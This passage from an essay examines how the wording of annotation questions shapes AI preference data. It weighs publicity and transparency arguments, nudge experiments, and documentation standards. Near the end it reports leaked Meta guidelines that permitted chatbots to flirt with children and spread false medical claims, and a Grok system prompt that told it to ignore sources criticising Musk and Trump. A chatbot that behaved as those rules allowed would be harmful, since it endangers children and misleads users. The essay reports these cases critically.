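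The question about a "needless lecture" fails because it assumes that the warning in B is needless, which is a large part of what annotators should be deciding. Publishing the reason for the wording would also defeat the company's purpose. The company wants to say that people preferred A, and nobody should believe this after learning how it chose the wording. It also can't expect a user who might get hurt to accept subscription revenue as a justification. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists loaded questions like this among the ways designers could manipulate the values an AI system learns from the public.

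Reasonable people can disagree about the question that mentions illness. Its supporters would say the reminder is true and any careful annotator would want to consider it. Its critics would say it leaves out the people who will fast anyway and would be safer with instructions. Adding that fact would help, but the designer would still have to decide how prominent to make each fact. That means judging how much weight to give an unlikely but severe harm, which is what the developer wanted to learn from the annotators.

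The designer's reasons matter even when the wording is good. Baum warns that designers could choose "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". If the company had found that the balanced question also favoured A, and used it only for that reason, nobody could tell from reading the question. The company's reason would hardly matter in a single comparison.

A company that always picks whichever defensible wording gives the answer it wants could, over thousands of questions, build a heavily biased dataset out of questions that each look fine. Designers should therefore apply the publicity test to their method for choosing wordings as well as to the wordings themselves, because they could not publicly defend a policy of using whichever acceptable question gives their preferred answer.

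### Steering people towards an algorithm's assumptions

In a harder case, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced people to judge routes in a delivery game the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. The researchers published their aim and methods, though the work sounds like changing people to suit the machine. Disclosure to participants needn't defeat the purpose either. A designer could tell them, "Our algorithm will treat your answer as a judgment about points earned so far, so please judge by that." This is much like telling voters how officials will count their ballots, and participants who cooperate would give more useful answers.

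The reason for the steering is easier to defend in the game than it would be for an AI assistant, because the researchers could check the game's result against known scoring rules. A designer whose algorithm ignores everything before the user's latest message might train annotators to ignore it too. If the user had mentioned an eating disorder earlier in the conversation, that training would remove a consideration that annotators cared about.

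If someone with an eating disorder asks why a question was worded to steer answers, "This makes our formula fit" is a poor reason, and "This helps us learn what people already think" is a much better one, though the designer would need evidence that it is true. Being open about the steering is not enough to meet the publicity condition, and if the disclosure appears only in a research paper, it reaches mainly other researchers. Annotators and users may never hear of it.

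### Bad framings that pass, and good ones that conflict

Hansen and Jespersen argue that an influence can meet the publicity principle and still be unacceptable. Their example comes from Thaler and Sunstein, who asked whether a government could use subliminal advertising if it announced this in advance. Thaler and Sunstein thought not, because people still couldn't see the messages and so couldn't monitor them. Hansen and Jespersen point out that this adds a new requirement, visibility, which would also exclude some nudges that Thaler and Sunstein like. One is the stripes painted on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, which slow drivers by making them feel they are speeding up.

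A visibility requirement also puts designers in an awkward position, because they must choose some arrangement and may know that it has effects nobody will notice. They neglect the people they influence if they ignore those effects, but they break the requirement if they use them.

Hansen and Jespersen instead call a nudge transparent if the person being nudged can reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself. The picture of a fly in a urinal, which encourages men to aim, is transparent. A doctor's clever description of treatment options is not, even though the patient thinks carefully before choosing. Most wordings of annotation questions resemble the doctor's description.

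This objection is serious for anyone who thinks that meeting the publicity condition is enough to justify a choice. It is weaker against Kant's version, which was meant only to identify wrongs. Unlike road planners, designers can also escape the awkward position by showing annotators both wordings. Experiments address the separate question of what people do once they know about a framing.

Another problem is that disclosure may not protect a minority from a question the majority accepts. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, observe that almost any nudge will push some people against their own preferences, even when it benefits most of the population. Suppose the user in our example is fasting for religious reasons, and the designer asks annotators, "Which reply better protects the user from an unhealthy practice?" A majority who never fast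 might see nothing wrong with the question even after full disclosure, but people whose religion includes fasting would have good reason to object to it.

The best reply is that a framing has to be defensible to the people affected, not just popular with most of them. Rawls's idea of public reasons helps here, because a reason like "this practice is unhealthy" takes one side in a dispute that the question should leave open. But people also disagree about fairness, safety and freedom, and critics of Rawls have asked why a designer may appeal to those values and not to religious ones. There is no clean way to list the acceptable reasons. A vote on the framing wouldn't settle the matter either, because somebody would have to word the ballot question. Baum argues more generally that society's values can't determine how designers should measure them, because the result depends on the method.

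Several conflicting framings could pass even with an agreed list of acceptable reasons. In *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice*, Kelly imagines a cafeteria director deciding which dish to put at the front of the line. Either choice would be well meant, since greens with Chilean sea bass would be healthier for the customers and egg salad from local farms would be better for the environment. She can use evidence about framing to predict how many people will take each dish, but not to decide whether to care more about her customers or about everyone else.

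Annotation has the same problem. A designer could ask "Which reply is best for this user?" or "Which reply would be best to give everyone who sends this request?" This user may be a healthy adult who has fasted before, while a few others who send the same request may be dangerously ill. A designer could defend either question in public, and the two may train opposite behaviour. The publicity condition rules out the "needless lecture" but doesn't determine which of these to use. I would still keep the condition because ruling out bad options is useful, but someone has to choose between the questions that remain.

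### Publicity without control

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, explains why it matters who that somebody is. For Schmidt, one party has alien control over another if it can influence the other's life and the other doesn't control that power. This holds even if the first party never uses the power, or uses it kindly. Critics had objected that nudging gives governments alien control over citizens because nudges are hard to notice. Schmidt replies that governments can avoid this by making nudges transparent and putting them under democratic control, and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

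Suppose you ask your partner to lock away your sweets, and you agree that you can have the key back with a day's notice. Your partner now interferes with what you eat, but you still control the arrangement. If you couldn't get the key back, you would have consented to the arrangement without controlling it. Citizens can have this kind of control without approving every policy, as long as elections, courts and independent watchdogs let them challenge what officials do. To use that control, they need to know what a policy does and why, both before and after it takes effect.

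An AI company could publish every question it asks annotators and still give users no power to change them. Users who read that a certain wording encourages refusals could complain or switch to another assistant. Switching is a weak form of control if other companies ask similar questions, and it doesn't help a job applicant when the employer chose the assistant that reads the application. Annotators who accept a task have consented to it, but they usually can't change it either.

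Schmidt thinks private companies' nudges typically lack both transparency and democratic control, and argues that governments should restrict, replace or counteract some of them. Schmidt also warns that framing may be harder to spot than other nudges and needs more care where oversight is poor. Norman Daniels and James Sabin similarly treated publicity as only one of several conditions for fair limits on health care.

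Democratic control has its own risks, since politicians may have worse reasons than designers for preferring a particular wording, and a majority could use its control to favour its own views. Schmidt answers that a working democracy does more than count votes and includes rights, courts and groups that contest decisions. That is a reasonable answer for a government's nudges, but no comparable institutions automatically cover a company's annotation tasks, so somebody would have to build them or extend existing ones.

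### Does transparency matter if people can resist?

Some philosophers argue that a nudge must be transparent to be permissible, because people can't resist an influence they don't know about. De Marco and Douglas set out the argument in three steps: a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, it is easy to resist only if people can easily become aware of it, and they can easily become aware of it only if it is transparent.

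De Marco and Douglas reject the second claim. They imagine a company whose chief executive secretly has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. Liliana feels tempted, reminds herself of her diet and moves on. Neither knows that anyone is trying to influence them, and both seem to resist without much trouble.

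Someone could object that Liliana resisted the temptation but not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means deliberately defying the person behind it. De Marco and Douglas answer that resistance in this sense matters little morally. If it mattered much, a very weak influence would be seriously objectionable whenever people failed to notice it, even if they easily acted on their own values anyway.

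Their argument removes one reason for transparency, and they take no position on others, such as holding the people behind a nudge to account. The argument also applies poorly to annotation. Jacob and Liliana already know what they want, but an annotator may still be forming a preference while answering, in which case being able to choose the other reply gives them little protection. Users have even less protection because they can't resist the wording of a question that somebody else answered months earlier. The case for telling users about the wording therefore has to rest on what designers owe the people affected by their choices.

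## What happens when a framing is disclosed?

A designer can disclose a framing to the people who answer the question or to outsiders. Researchers have run experiments on what respondents do when they learn about an influence on them. The most vivid evidence of how outsiders react comes from leaked documents.

### Warning people about a default

Most of the experiments are about defaults, the options that take effect if someone does nothing. Luc Bovens thought that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Members of Britain's House of Lords raised a similar worry in a 2011 report. If they were right, a designer who disclosed a framing would lose much of the influence that made it worth choosing.

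In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with advance directives, forms on which people state what medical care they want if they become too ill to say. Alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* filled in hypothetical forms online, making decisions about five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The paper reports both 758 and 1,027 as the number of participants. Some forms had answers already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others in favour of comfort. Some participants learned about the ticked answers before they started, and others only after they finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

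| When people answered | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| After a warning, with the default in place | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Again on a blank form, after learning about the default late | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning weakened the default but left more than half of its effect. With the warning, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments. The warning was fairly strong, because participants learned that other people had received the opposite default, which gave them little reason to treat the ticked answers as advice. The result from the blank form is more worrying for elicitation designers, because people who knew about the default and had to answer afresh still leaned towards the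 answers that somebody else had ticked for them.

The default had no effect when people were asked more generally whether they would rather live longer or suffer less. More than three quarters of each group chose less suffering, as we would expect if framing matters most where people have no settled view. But in another study, where seriously ill patients filled in real directives, the default swayed their answers to the general question too, so whether people have a settled view on a question may depend on the group.

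Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, went further and told people how the default was meant to affect their choices. They ran seven experiments with 210 to 817 people each. In one, they gave away hot chocolate at a university, with a sign stating whether it came with whipped cream by default. Among customers who also saw a sign explaining the default and its purpose, 90% took cream when it was the default and 2% when it wasn't. Without the explanation, the figures were 100% and 6%. Across four of the other experiments, the default moved choices by 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

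*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest meta-analysis and covers 23 publications and 15,855 participants. Transparent nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage is fragile. It disappears in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. Some corrections for publication bias reduce it to about zero, while another raises it to 0.40. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, which could have inflated the average. An earlier version of the analysis, which Maniadis co-wrote, found no difference.

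Bruns led one of the included studies in 2018. People in a laboratory could contribute money to reducing carbon emissions, with a default amount suggested. Some learned that the default might influence them, some its purpose, and some both. In comparisons of 210 to 333 people, none of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

Disclosing a default, then, probably seldom weakens it much. It is less clear whether the same is true of a question's wording, since 103 of the 117 effects in the meta-analysis are about defaults. An annotation form with an AI judge's score already filled in closely resembles a default, but a leading question works differently. The category nearest to leading questions in the meta-analysis is nudges that change the information people see. It has only nine measured effects on behaviour, with an average of −0.06 and a confidence interval from −0.19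 to 0.06, which is compatible with no loss or a modest one.

### Why survival cuts both ways

These results are encouraging for a designer who wants to be open. The experiments on defaults give little reason to fear that annotators who learn about a framing will overcompensate for it. A designer who still wants to keep a framing secret should have evidence that disclosure would spoil the answers.

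Disclosure can distort the data, though. In one of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, people imagined choosing features for a rented apartment. When they learned which features the landlord wanted them to take, they took fewer of the expensive ones that mainly benefited him, an average of 4.9 instead of 6.1. They did this whether or not those features were the default, and the default still influenced their choices. Annotators who learn that a company hopes for fewer refusals might similarly push back.

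The same results are discouraging for the annotator, because people who knew about an influence were still affected by it. *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) takes a more generous view, arguing that people who keep following a nudge when they know how it works signal that they don't object to the choice. If that were right, a designer could disclose a loaded question, get the same answers and treat them as approved.

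Another of Steffel and colleagues' experiments counts against this. People who only read a disclosure chose 4.4 more features when they had to opt out than when they had to opt in. When people also wrote down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature before choosing, the gap fell to 2.4. In a follow-up study, making people wait 60 seconds had no such effect. If people had knowingly accepted the default, a short note would probably not have nearly halved its influence. The researchers' explanation is that a default directs people's attention to reasons for accepting it, and that people who know this still don't know how to correct for it.

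Their participants rated the landlord's conduct as more ethical (4.98 out of 7, against 4.42) and were more willing to deal with him again when he explained the default before they chose rather than afterwards. These ratings are all above the middle of the scale, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a default they found outrageous. But it does suggest a problem with using disclosure as a safeguard, because a company that explains its slanted question in advance may gain annotators' trust while the question still slants their answers.

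### Learning that your answers will train an AI

Annotators may also learn what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. They earned a small percentage of the result of one round, so rejecting an offer could cost them money, though only cents.

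Researchers recruited 217 people for an experiment and told some of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon and a line of text reminded them of this in every round. They rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3) than participants who were told nothing about training. In another experiment, with 339 recruits, some participants were told that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those training it for themselves, so self-interest can't fully explain the extra rejections.

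In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments. They invited participants to play again and told them their answers would not train anything this time. People who had trained an AI before kept their new behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that it had become a habit.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments, in which the AI had the other role and would learn how to respond to offers that participants made later. Accepting low offers would have earned participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers in the future, but participants rejected them anyway. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on an intuition about fairness than on deliberate calculation.

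Treiman and colleagues present these results as a warning, because developers often assume that training data show how people normally behave. The warning is fair if a developer wants to predict how people bargain, but it applies less clearly to an AI assistant, where the developer wants to know how the system *should* behave. Someone who turns down $2 because machines ought to make fair offers is expressing a view on that. In the fasting example, an annotator who thinks only one person will read the reply might choose the instructions, while one who knows that training will make such replies more common might choose the advice to see a doctor. Hiding the purpose would change the question annotators answer without revealing a truer preference.

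Telling people about a default had little effect on their choices, but telling them about AI training had a clear effect. This may be because a warning about a default leaves the question unchanged, while AI training is a new purpose that gives people something else to decide. The purpose is part of the framing, so an elicitation designer has to justify it like any other part.

This game is very different from annotation. People paid to compare chatbot replies usually know they are working on an AI, so the useful comparison is between a vague statement of purpose and a specific one. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so participants had to guess. The researchers expect people to adapt if told the method. For example, people might punish an AI more if they knew it was trying to maximise its own earnings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues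 cite this work alongside evidence that annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" differently, and argue that feedback is better understood as survey answers than as an observation of stable preferences.

### What to tell annotators, and when

Because the purpose of a task can change how annotators answer, designers should state it before the task starts, in the same words to everyone. They should explain what an annotator's choice does, as in "If people tend to choose replies like this, the assistant will give them more often to everyone who asks." A statement like "Help us improve our AI" is too vague. A designer who worries that the explanation will affect answers can show it to a random half of the annotators in a trial and compare the two groups.

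Introducing the purpose halfway through would be worse than stating it from the start or leaving it out, because the reward model would then be trained on a mix of answers to two different questions. If habits persist as they did in the ultimatum game, experienced annotators won't go back to their old answers when told that the next batch is only a test, so a designer who wants a comparison group needs new people.

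Telling annotators during the task that a question tends to favour reply A probably won't remove the bias, but asking them to give a reason for choosing each reply before they decide might reduce it. Writing reasons takes time, so it makes most sense for close and contested comparisons. Nobody in these experiments rated hundreds of replies in a day, and the benefit might fade once writing reasons becomes routine.

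Designers shouldn't wait until the end to explain a slanted question and rely on a debriefing to repair the answers. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, an 11-point difference remained after people had learned the truth and answered again, and Steffel and colleagues' participants thought less of a landlord who explained himself late. Some details, such as which questions were attention checks, do have to wait until the end.

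### When outsiders read the instructions

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Horwitz revealed the contents of a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots. Under these standards, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, Meta did not necessarily regard acceptable replies as "ideal or even preferable", only as tolerable. Even so, someone who labels replies by these standards would record no violation when a chatbot flirted with a child.

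Global News, citing the Reuters investigation, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Particle.news' *Meta Confirms AI Guidelines Letting Chatbots Flirt With Children* adds that the company called these passages erroneous and admitted enforcing its rules inconsistently. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter that Meta hadn't revised the rules until Reuters made them public, although Meta had removed the passages slightly before then.

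The instructions at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, caused a different kind of controversy. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* (February 2025) draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI told its "tutors", the annotators who help train its chatbot Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Its sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. According to CBS News, xAI also wrote in the onboarding documents that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

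The advice about balance is easy to defend on its own, but tutors have to decide which debates have only one good side, and they do so after reading which ideology to watch for. People who look for one kind of slant will probably find more of it than of the opposite kind. The documents alone can't show how much this changed Grok's replies.

xAI's reaction to another exposure that month is easier to trace. It involved a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, rather than instructions for annotators. VentureBeat reported that a user had posted screenshots in which Grok 3's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune (2025). When Fortune's journalists tried the same questions themselves, Grok answered that Musk does amplify disinformation.

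### What leaks can show about publicity

The Meta case is good evidence for actually disclosing a framing rather than just imagining its disclosure. Several departments approved the passages about children, but the prospect of publicity led the company to drop them as soon as an outsider asked about them. Internal review failed, perhaps because the approvers never imagined having to explain the rules to a parent, or because they did and misjudged the reaction.

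Exposure seems to work best against a rule that contradicts what a company says about itself, and less well against a slant the company is proud of. Musk had already criticised "woke AI" in public and promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, so the leaked tutor instructions revealed his company's methods more than its aims. Customers who share those aims may have liked what they read. The prompt that protected Musk and Trump was much harder to reconcile with a promise of unfiltered answers, and xAI's chief engineer disowned it.

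Leaks are also a very unrepresentative sample of instructions, because employees rarely risk their jobs to reveal a sensible definition of "helpful", and journalists quote the worst lines of a 200-page document. We can't use leaks to estimate how much guidance is indefensible, or how companies would react if outsiders read all of it. But even in a selected sample, one bad rule shows that internal approval can fail.

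Selection hides some problems and exaggerates others. Leaked sentences tend to be shocking ones, but the most influential framings may be dull. An instruction to prefer the shorter reply when two seem equally good would never make the news, and neither would a balanced question that a company chose because it produced the most profitable answers. Outsiders can't detect that kind of choice without knowing the company's reasons, which can take a lot of work to uncover. For *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Washington Post journalists relied on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI to link looser limits on sexual material to a push for more use, at a time when Musk was championing a measure of how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

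Willison understood why Meta kept its standards confidential, but called documents of this kind some of the best available descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. A leaked final version doesn't show what its writers considered and rejected. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded every draft, marked-up revision and final version of the standards, along with the guidelines for evaluators and a list of known gaps and exceptions.

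## What should the documentation of a feedback exercise record?

Hawley's list of demands is a fairly good guide to what a designer should record about any feedback exercise. A designer who waits for a senator's letter before recording this information will lose some of it, because no one can find out afterwards how annotators would have answered a question they weren't asked.

### From datasheets to CrowdWorkSheets

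The idea of a standard record for AI data comes from electronics, where each component has a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a similar sheet for each dataset, covering its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data, which describe, among other things, whose language a dataset contains and who annotated it. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for systems that learn from rewards. Developers record what they want the system to optimise and update the report as the system changes.

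A careful developer could use any of these to record the question annotators were asked. But none of them is mainly about wording, so it's possible to complete all three without mentioning that annotators had to pick the more "helpful" reply.

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) made wording a separate item to document. Their framework covers a dataset from task design to release, and they object to the common practice of treating crowdworkers as interchangeable.

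| Stage | Some of the questions developers answer |
|---|---|
| Task formulation | Which parts of the task are subjective? What do you assume about annotators? |
| Selecting annotators | Which perspectives did you seek out or screen out? Does the pool include the communities a model may affect? |
| Platform | How could annotators contact you, and did this influence their answers? What did you pay them? |
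| Analysis | Did you look for patterns in disagreement? How do individual answers relate to the final labels? |
| Release and maintenance | Could the annotations go out of date? Can annotators withdraw their data? |

The first stage also includes the questions that matter most for framing. Developers reproduce the exact instructions, explain how they chose the wording, and describe how they checked that annotators found it clear.

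Unclear instructions do more harm when annotators can't safely ask what they mean. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. Workers in that position have good reason to guess what the company wants instead of saying what they think.

To show how a developer might answer the questions, Díaz and colleagues invent a project in which annotators rate the toxicity of 20,000 tweets. The team borrows an existing definition of toxicity, and each member tries 50 of the tasks. The team then runs several small pilots with slightly different instructions and keeps the version that causes the least reported confusion.

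This is sensible, but a clear question can still be slanted, as in "Which reply avoids a needless lecture?" The team's pilots could also have shown how far each wording moved the ratings, but the sheet has no question about this. The team accepts that some annotators will give whatever answer they think it wants. It assumes that these answers are randomly distributed, but they won't be if the wording hints at what the team wants.

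Elicitation documentation therefore needs two questions that CrowdWorkSheets lacks: which wordings did you reject, and how did people's answers differ between them?

Other researchers have added to the list. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes Shimorina and Belz's Human Evaluation Datasheet, which covers experiments with human evaluators instead of collections of text. In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues want designers to state whether they asked about a named quality, such as harmlessness, or simply asked which output was better, and whether they defined the quality or left that to annotators.

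Readers need these facts to make sense of disagreement. When two annotators disagree about what is "harmful" despite receiving a detailed definition, they may have read it differently, and the designer will want to fix that. If nobody received a definition, their disagreement may be what the designer set out to measure. Kirk and colleagues also discuss a Stanford dataset that treats upvotes on the discussion site Reddit as a sign of helpfulness, although the voters were never asked about helpfulness. A record with a line for the exact question would have to leave it blank, which would show readers that helpfulness was inferred from the votes.

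### What pollsters have to publish

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires pollsters to disclose the exact wording and presentation of every question whose results they report, at the time they release the results. They must also disclose the instructions and any earlier material that might reasonably be expected to influence the answers. For example, a pollster who describes a violent crime before asking about prison sentences must disclose the description as well as the question.

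The 2021 version of the rule, which appears in AAPOR (2023), already required exact wording, but its examples of data collection didn't include AI-assisted interviews. The 2026 code includes them and covers instructions to chatbots as well as to people. An AI judge's prompt is the obvious equivalent in AI feedback. The code also bars pollsters from calling AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". By the same standard, a company that gets most of its comparisons from an AI judge shouldn't call the result "human preferences".

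Developers couldn't adopt the code unchanged, though. It doesn't require pollsters to explain why they chose a wording or what else they tried. It strongly encourages them to provide screenshots but doesn't require it, although the layout of an annotation screen can matter as much as the question. The duty to disclose begins when a pollster releases results, to the public or to a client. An AI company may never release its annotators' answers, only a model trained on them, so a similar rule for developers would have to apply when the company releases the model.

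### Asking people to price a coastline

Contingent valuation is closer to AI feedback than most polling is, because it asks people for judgments they have probably never made before. Economists use it to put a price on things nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, usually by asking people what they would pay to protect them. The answers can affect how much a polluter owes. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) describes the debate about the validity of such answers as "highly charged". The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) therefore asked a panel of social scientists, led by two Nobel laureates, to assess the method, and the panel reported in 1993.

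The panel wanted every study to reproduce the exact wording and order of its questionnaire, along with anything else respondents received, such as letters sent in advance. It also put the burden on designers to show, through pretests or other experiments, that their survey didn't suffer from certain known faults, including respondents not understanding the task. The panel warned that many people answer questions without apparent difficulty even when they don't understand them.

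One of the panel's examples shows why it wanted tests as well as disclosure. It praised the report of a survey on the Exxon Valdez oil spill, conducted by Carson and others for the State of Alaska, as a model of how to document a questionnaire. But it criticised the same survey for not testing how its photographs had affected people's answers. The documentation made that omission visible, but it couldn't show what effect the photographs had.

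Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, went further and argued that people don't have a price in mind for a clean lake. They described an earlier experiment in which people judged how serious different kinds of death were for society by comparing each with a standard loss of money, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. Both groups gave almost the same multiples. They rated a death caused by alcohol, for example, at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, so the implied values differed about a hundredfold. People had fairly consistent views about which deaths were worse, but the dollar values depended almost entirely on the standard the researchers chose, so readers could not interpret the results without knowing it.

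Gregory and colleagues concluded that designers should work less like archaeologists, who uncover a value, and more like architects, who build a "defensible expression of value". If there is no hidden price to compare the answer with, designers have to defend the process that produced it. The process they propose has three features that a designer of AI feedback could use and record:

- Respondents judge values and experts supply facts. An annotator who rejects the fasting instructions because they think most people die after five days without food has made a factual mistake, and a note from a doctor could correct it. The record should include the note and name its source.
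- The question matches the decision. Asking what people would pay to clean a lake is a poor way to find out what a polluter should pay. Asking which reply an annotator likes is similarly a poor way to find out what an assistant should tell a stranger.
- The analyst checks whether people's judgments fit together, then recalculates the result with different weights to see how much it changes.

Their method needs long sessions with a small number of people, fewer than 100 in total. A developer couldn't use it for thousands of separate comparisons, but could use it to write the guidelines that annotators follow.

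### Checks to build in before anyone answers

If a designer collects only one answer per person, to one wording, in one order, even perfect documentation won't reveal how much the framing mattered. Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset must contain to measure this, and note that widely used feedback datasets mostly lack it, since the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The examples in this table are invented.

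| What to build in | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items in different sessions | The same two replies, a week later | Answers with no preference behind them |
| Equivalent wordings | "Which reply should the assistant give?" and "Which reply is the one the assistant should give?" | Preferences that depend on how somebody put the question |
| Random order | Reply A on the left for half of the annotators | People who settle for the first acceptable option |
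| Several items about one quality, and information about annotators | Five comparisons that each set a warning against an instruction | Groups that understand the quality differently |

Counting changed answers is not enough for the last check. Researchers can compare people from different groups who agree on nearly everything about harm, and see whether their answers to one item split by group. Such a split is called differential item functioning, and it suggests that the groups are reading that item differently. Designers can also take the much simpler step of interviewing a few annotators about what they took "helpful" to mean.

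Designers should decide which wordings they regard as equivalent before they see any results. Otherwise they can dismiss any awkward difference in the results by saying that the two wordings were different questions. Sometimes that will be true, as it arguably is for "more helpful" and "should give", but then the designers have to explain which question the developer needs answered.

They also have to choose between giving each wording to a random half of the annotators and giving both wordings to everyone. Splitting the annotators shows how far the wording moves the average answer. Giving everyone both wordings also shows whose answers changed, which matters when large changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, so the two questions should be asked in different sessions.

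Small pilots will miss all but the largest effects. If n people answer each wording, and shares p₁ and p₂ of them choose reply A, the difference between the shares has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For shares of 60% and 45%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points with 100 people per wording and 7 points with 400. A margin of 5 points takes about 750 people per wording. Most developers won't ask 1,500 people about one pair of replies, but they can use both wordings across many comparisons of the same type and estimate the average effect.

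Some answers ought to change when the question does, so consistency isn't always a good sign. The NOAA panel worried about studies in which people offered roughly the same amount to prevent a small environmental harm as a much larger one. A designer can test for this problem by asking about fasts of one, five and thirty days. If annotators choose the instructions equally often each time, they are probably reacting to the word "fast" rather than the danger.

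### A short record for one task

Suppose a developer wants annotators to compare replies to requests for risky health advice. It runs a pilot using the five-day fast example, in which reply A is again the one that gives instructions. Everything in this record is invented.

| Entry | What the designer writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which reply to reward when a request is legal but could endanger the user. |
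| Exact question | "Which reply should the assistant give? Consider both what the user asked for and what could happen if they follow the reply." Half of the annotators see the two considerations in the opposite order. |
| Explanation to annotators | "If people tend to choose replies like this, the assistant will give them more often to everyone who asks." |
| Interface | Two replies side by side, in random positions, with a button for each. No model names and no "no preference" button. Screenshot attached. |
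| Rejected wordings | "Which reply is more helpful?", because many pilot annotators told us they had ignored the risk. "Some people who fast for five days become seriously ill. Which reply should the assistant give?", because it leaves out people who will fast anyway. |
| Pilot | We assigned 800 annotators at random, 400 to each wording. With "more helpful", 60% chose A. With our final question, 49% did. The difference is 11 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). |
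| Known effects | In the final question, 52% chose A when the user's request came first and 46% when the consequences did, with 200 people in each group. This could be chance (−4 to 16 points), so we use both orders equally. Annotators had to choose, so an even split may hide indifference. |
| AI judge | Model and version number. Prompt: "Choose the reply the assistant should give. Consider both what the user asked for and what could happen if they follow the reply. Answer A or B." We ask twice with the replies swapped, and discard the comparison if the verdict changes. This happened in 28 of 200 trials. |
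| Version | 1.0, which we fixed before the main collection. We will date and publish any changes. |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the "more helpful" answers would give A a lead of 0.41, while the final question puts it 0.04 behind. The designer's choice of question therefore turned a clear win for the instructions into nearly a tie. An outsider who thinks adults should get the information they ask for can see from this record which decision to challenge, and that the stated reason for it is what some annotators said about ignoring the risk.

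They could also question the rule for the AI judge. Discarding every comparison in which the verdict changes probably removes the close cases, where the wording matters most. And unlike the annotators, the judge always sees the user's request mentioned first.

### Complete records of bad decisions

A designer can complete the record truthfully and still have behaved badly. For example, the company that asked about a "needless lecture" in order to keep its subscribers could publish the question, the pilot and its commercial reason, and the question would still fail the publicity condition. AAPOR forbids its members to cite adherence to its code as evidence of professional competence, and developers should be equally careful about citing a complete record as evidence that a question was fair.

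A less honest designer could try ten wordings, pick the most convenient one and record only two. The designer could adjust the recorded reasons for the choice even more easily. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) observes that people mostly write dataset documentation after the data exist, and by then the designer knows which answer needs defending. Depositing the question, the alternatives and the planned checks with an outsider before collection would make such misreporting harder. For lawsuits, the NOAA panel made the stronger suggestion that both sides approve the critical features of a survey in advance. A company's annotation task has no opposing side, so someone would have to appoint one.

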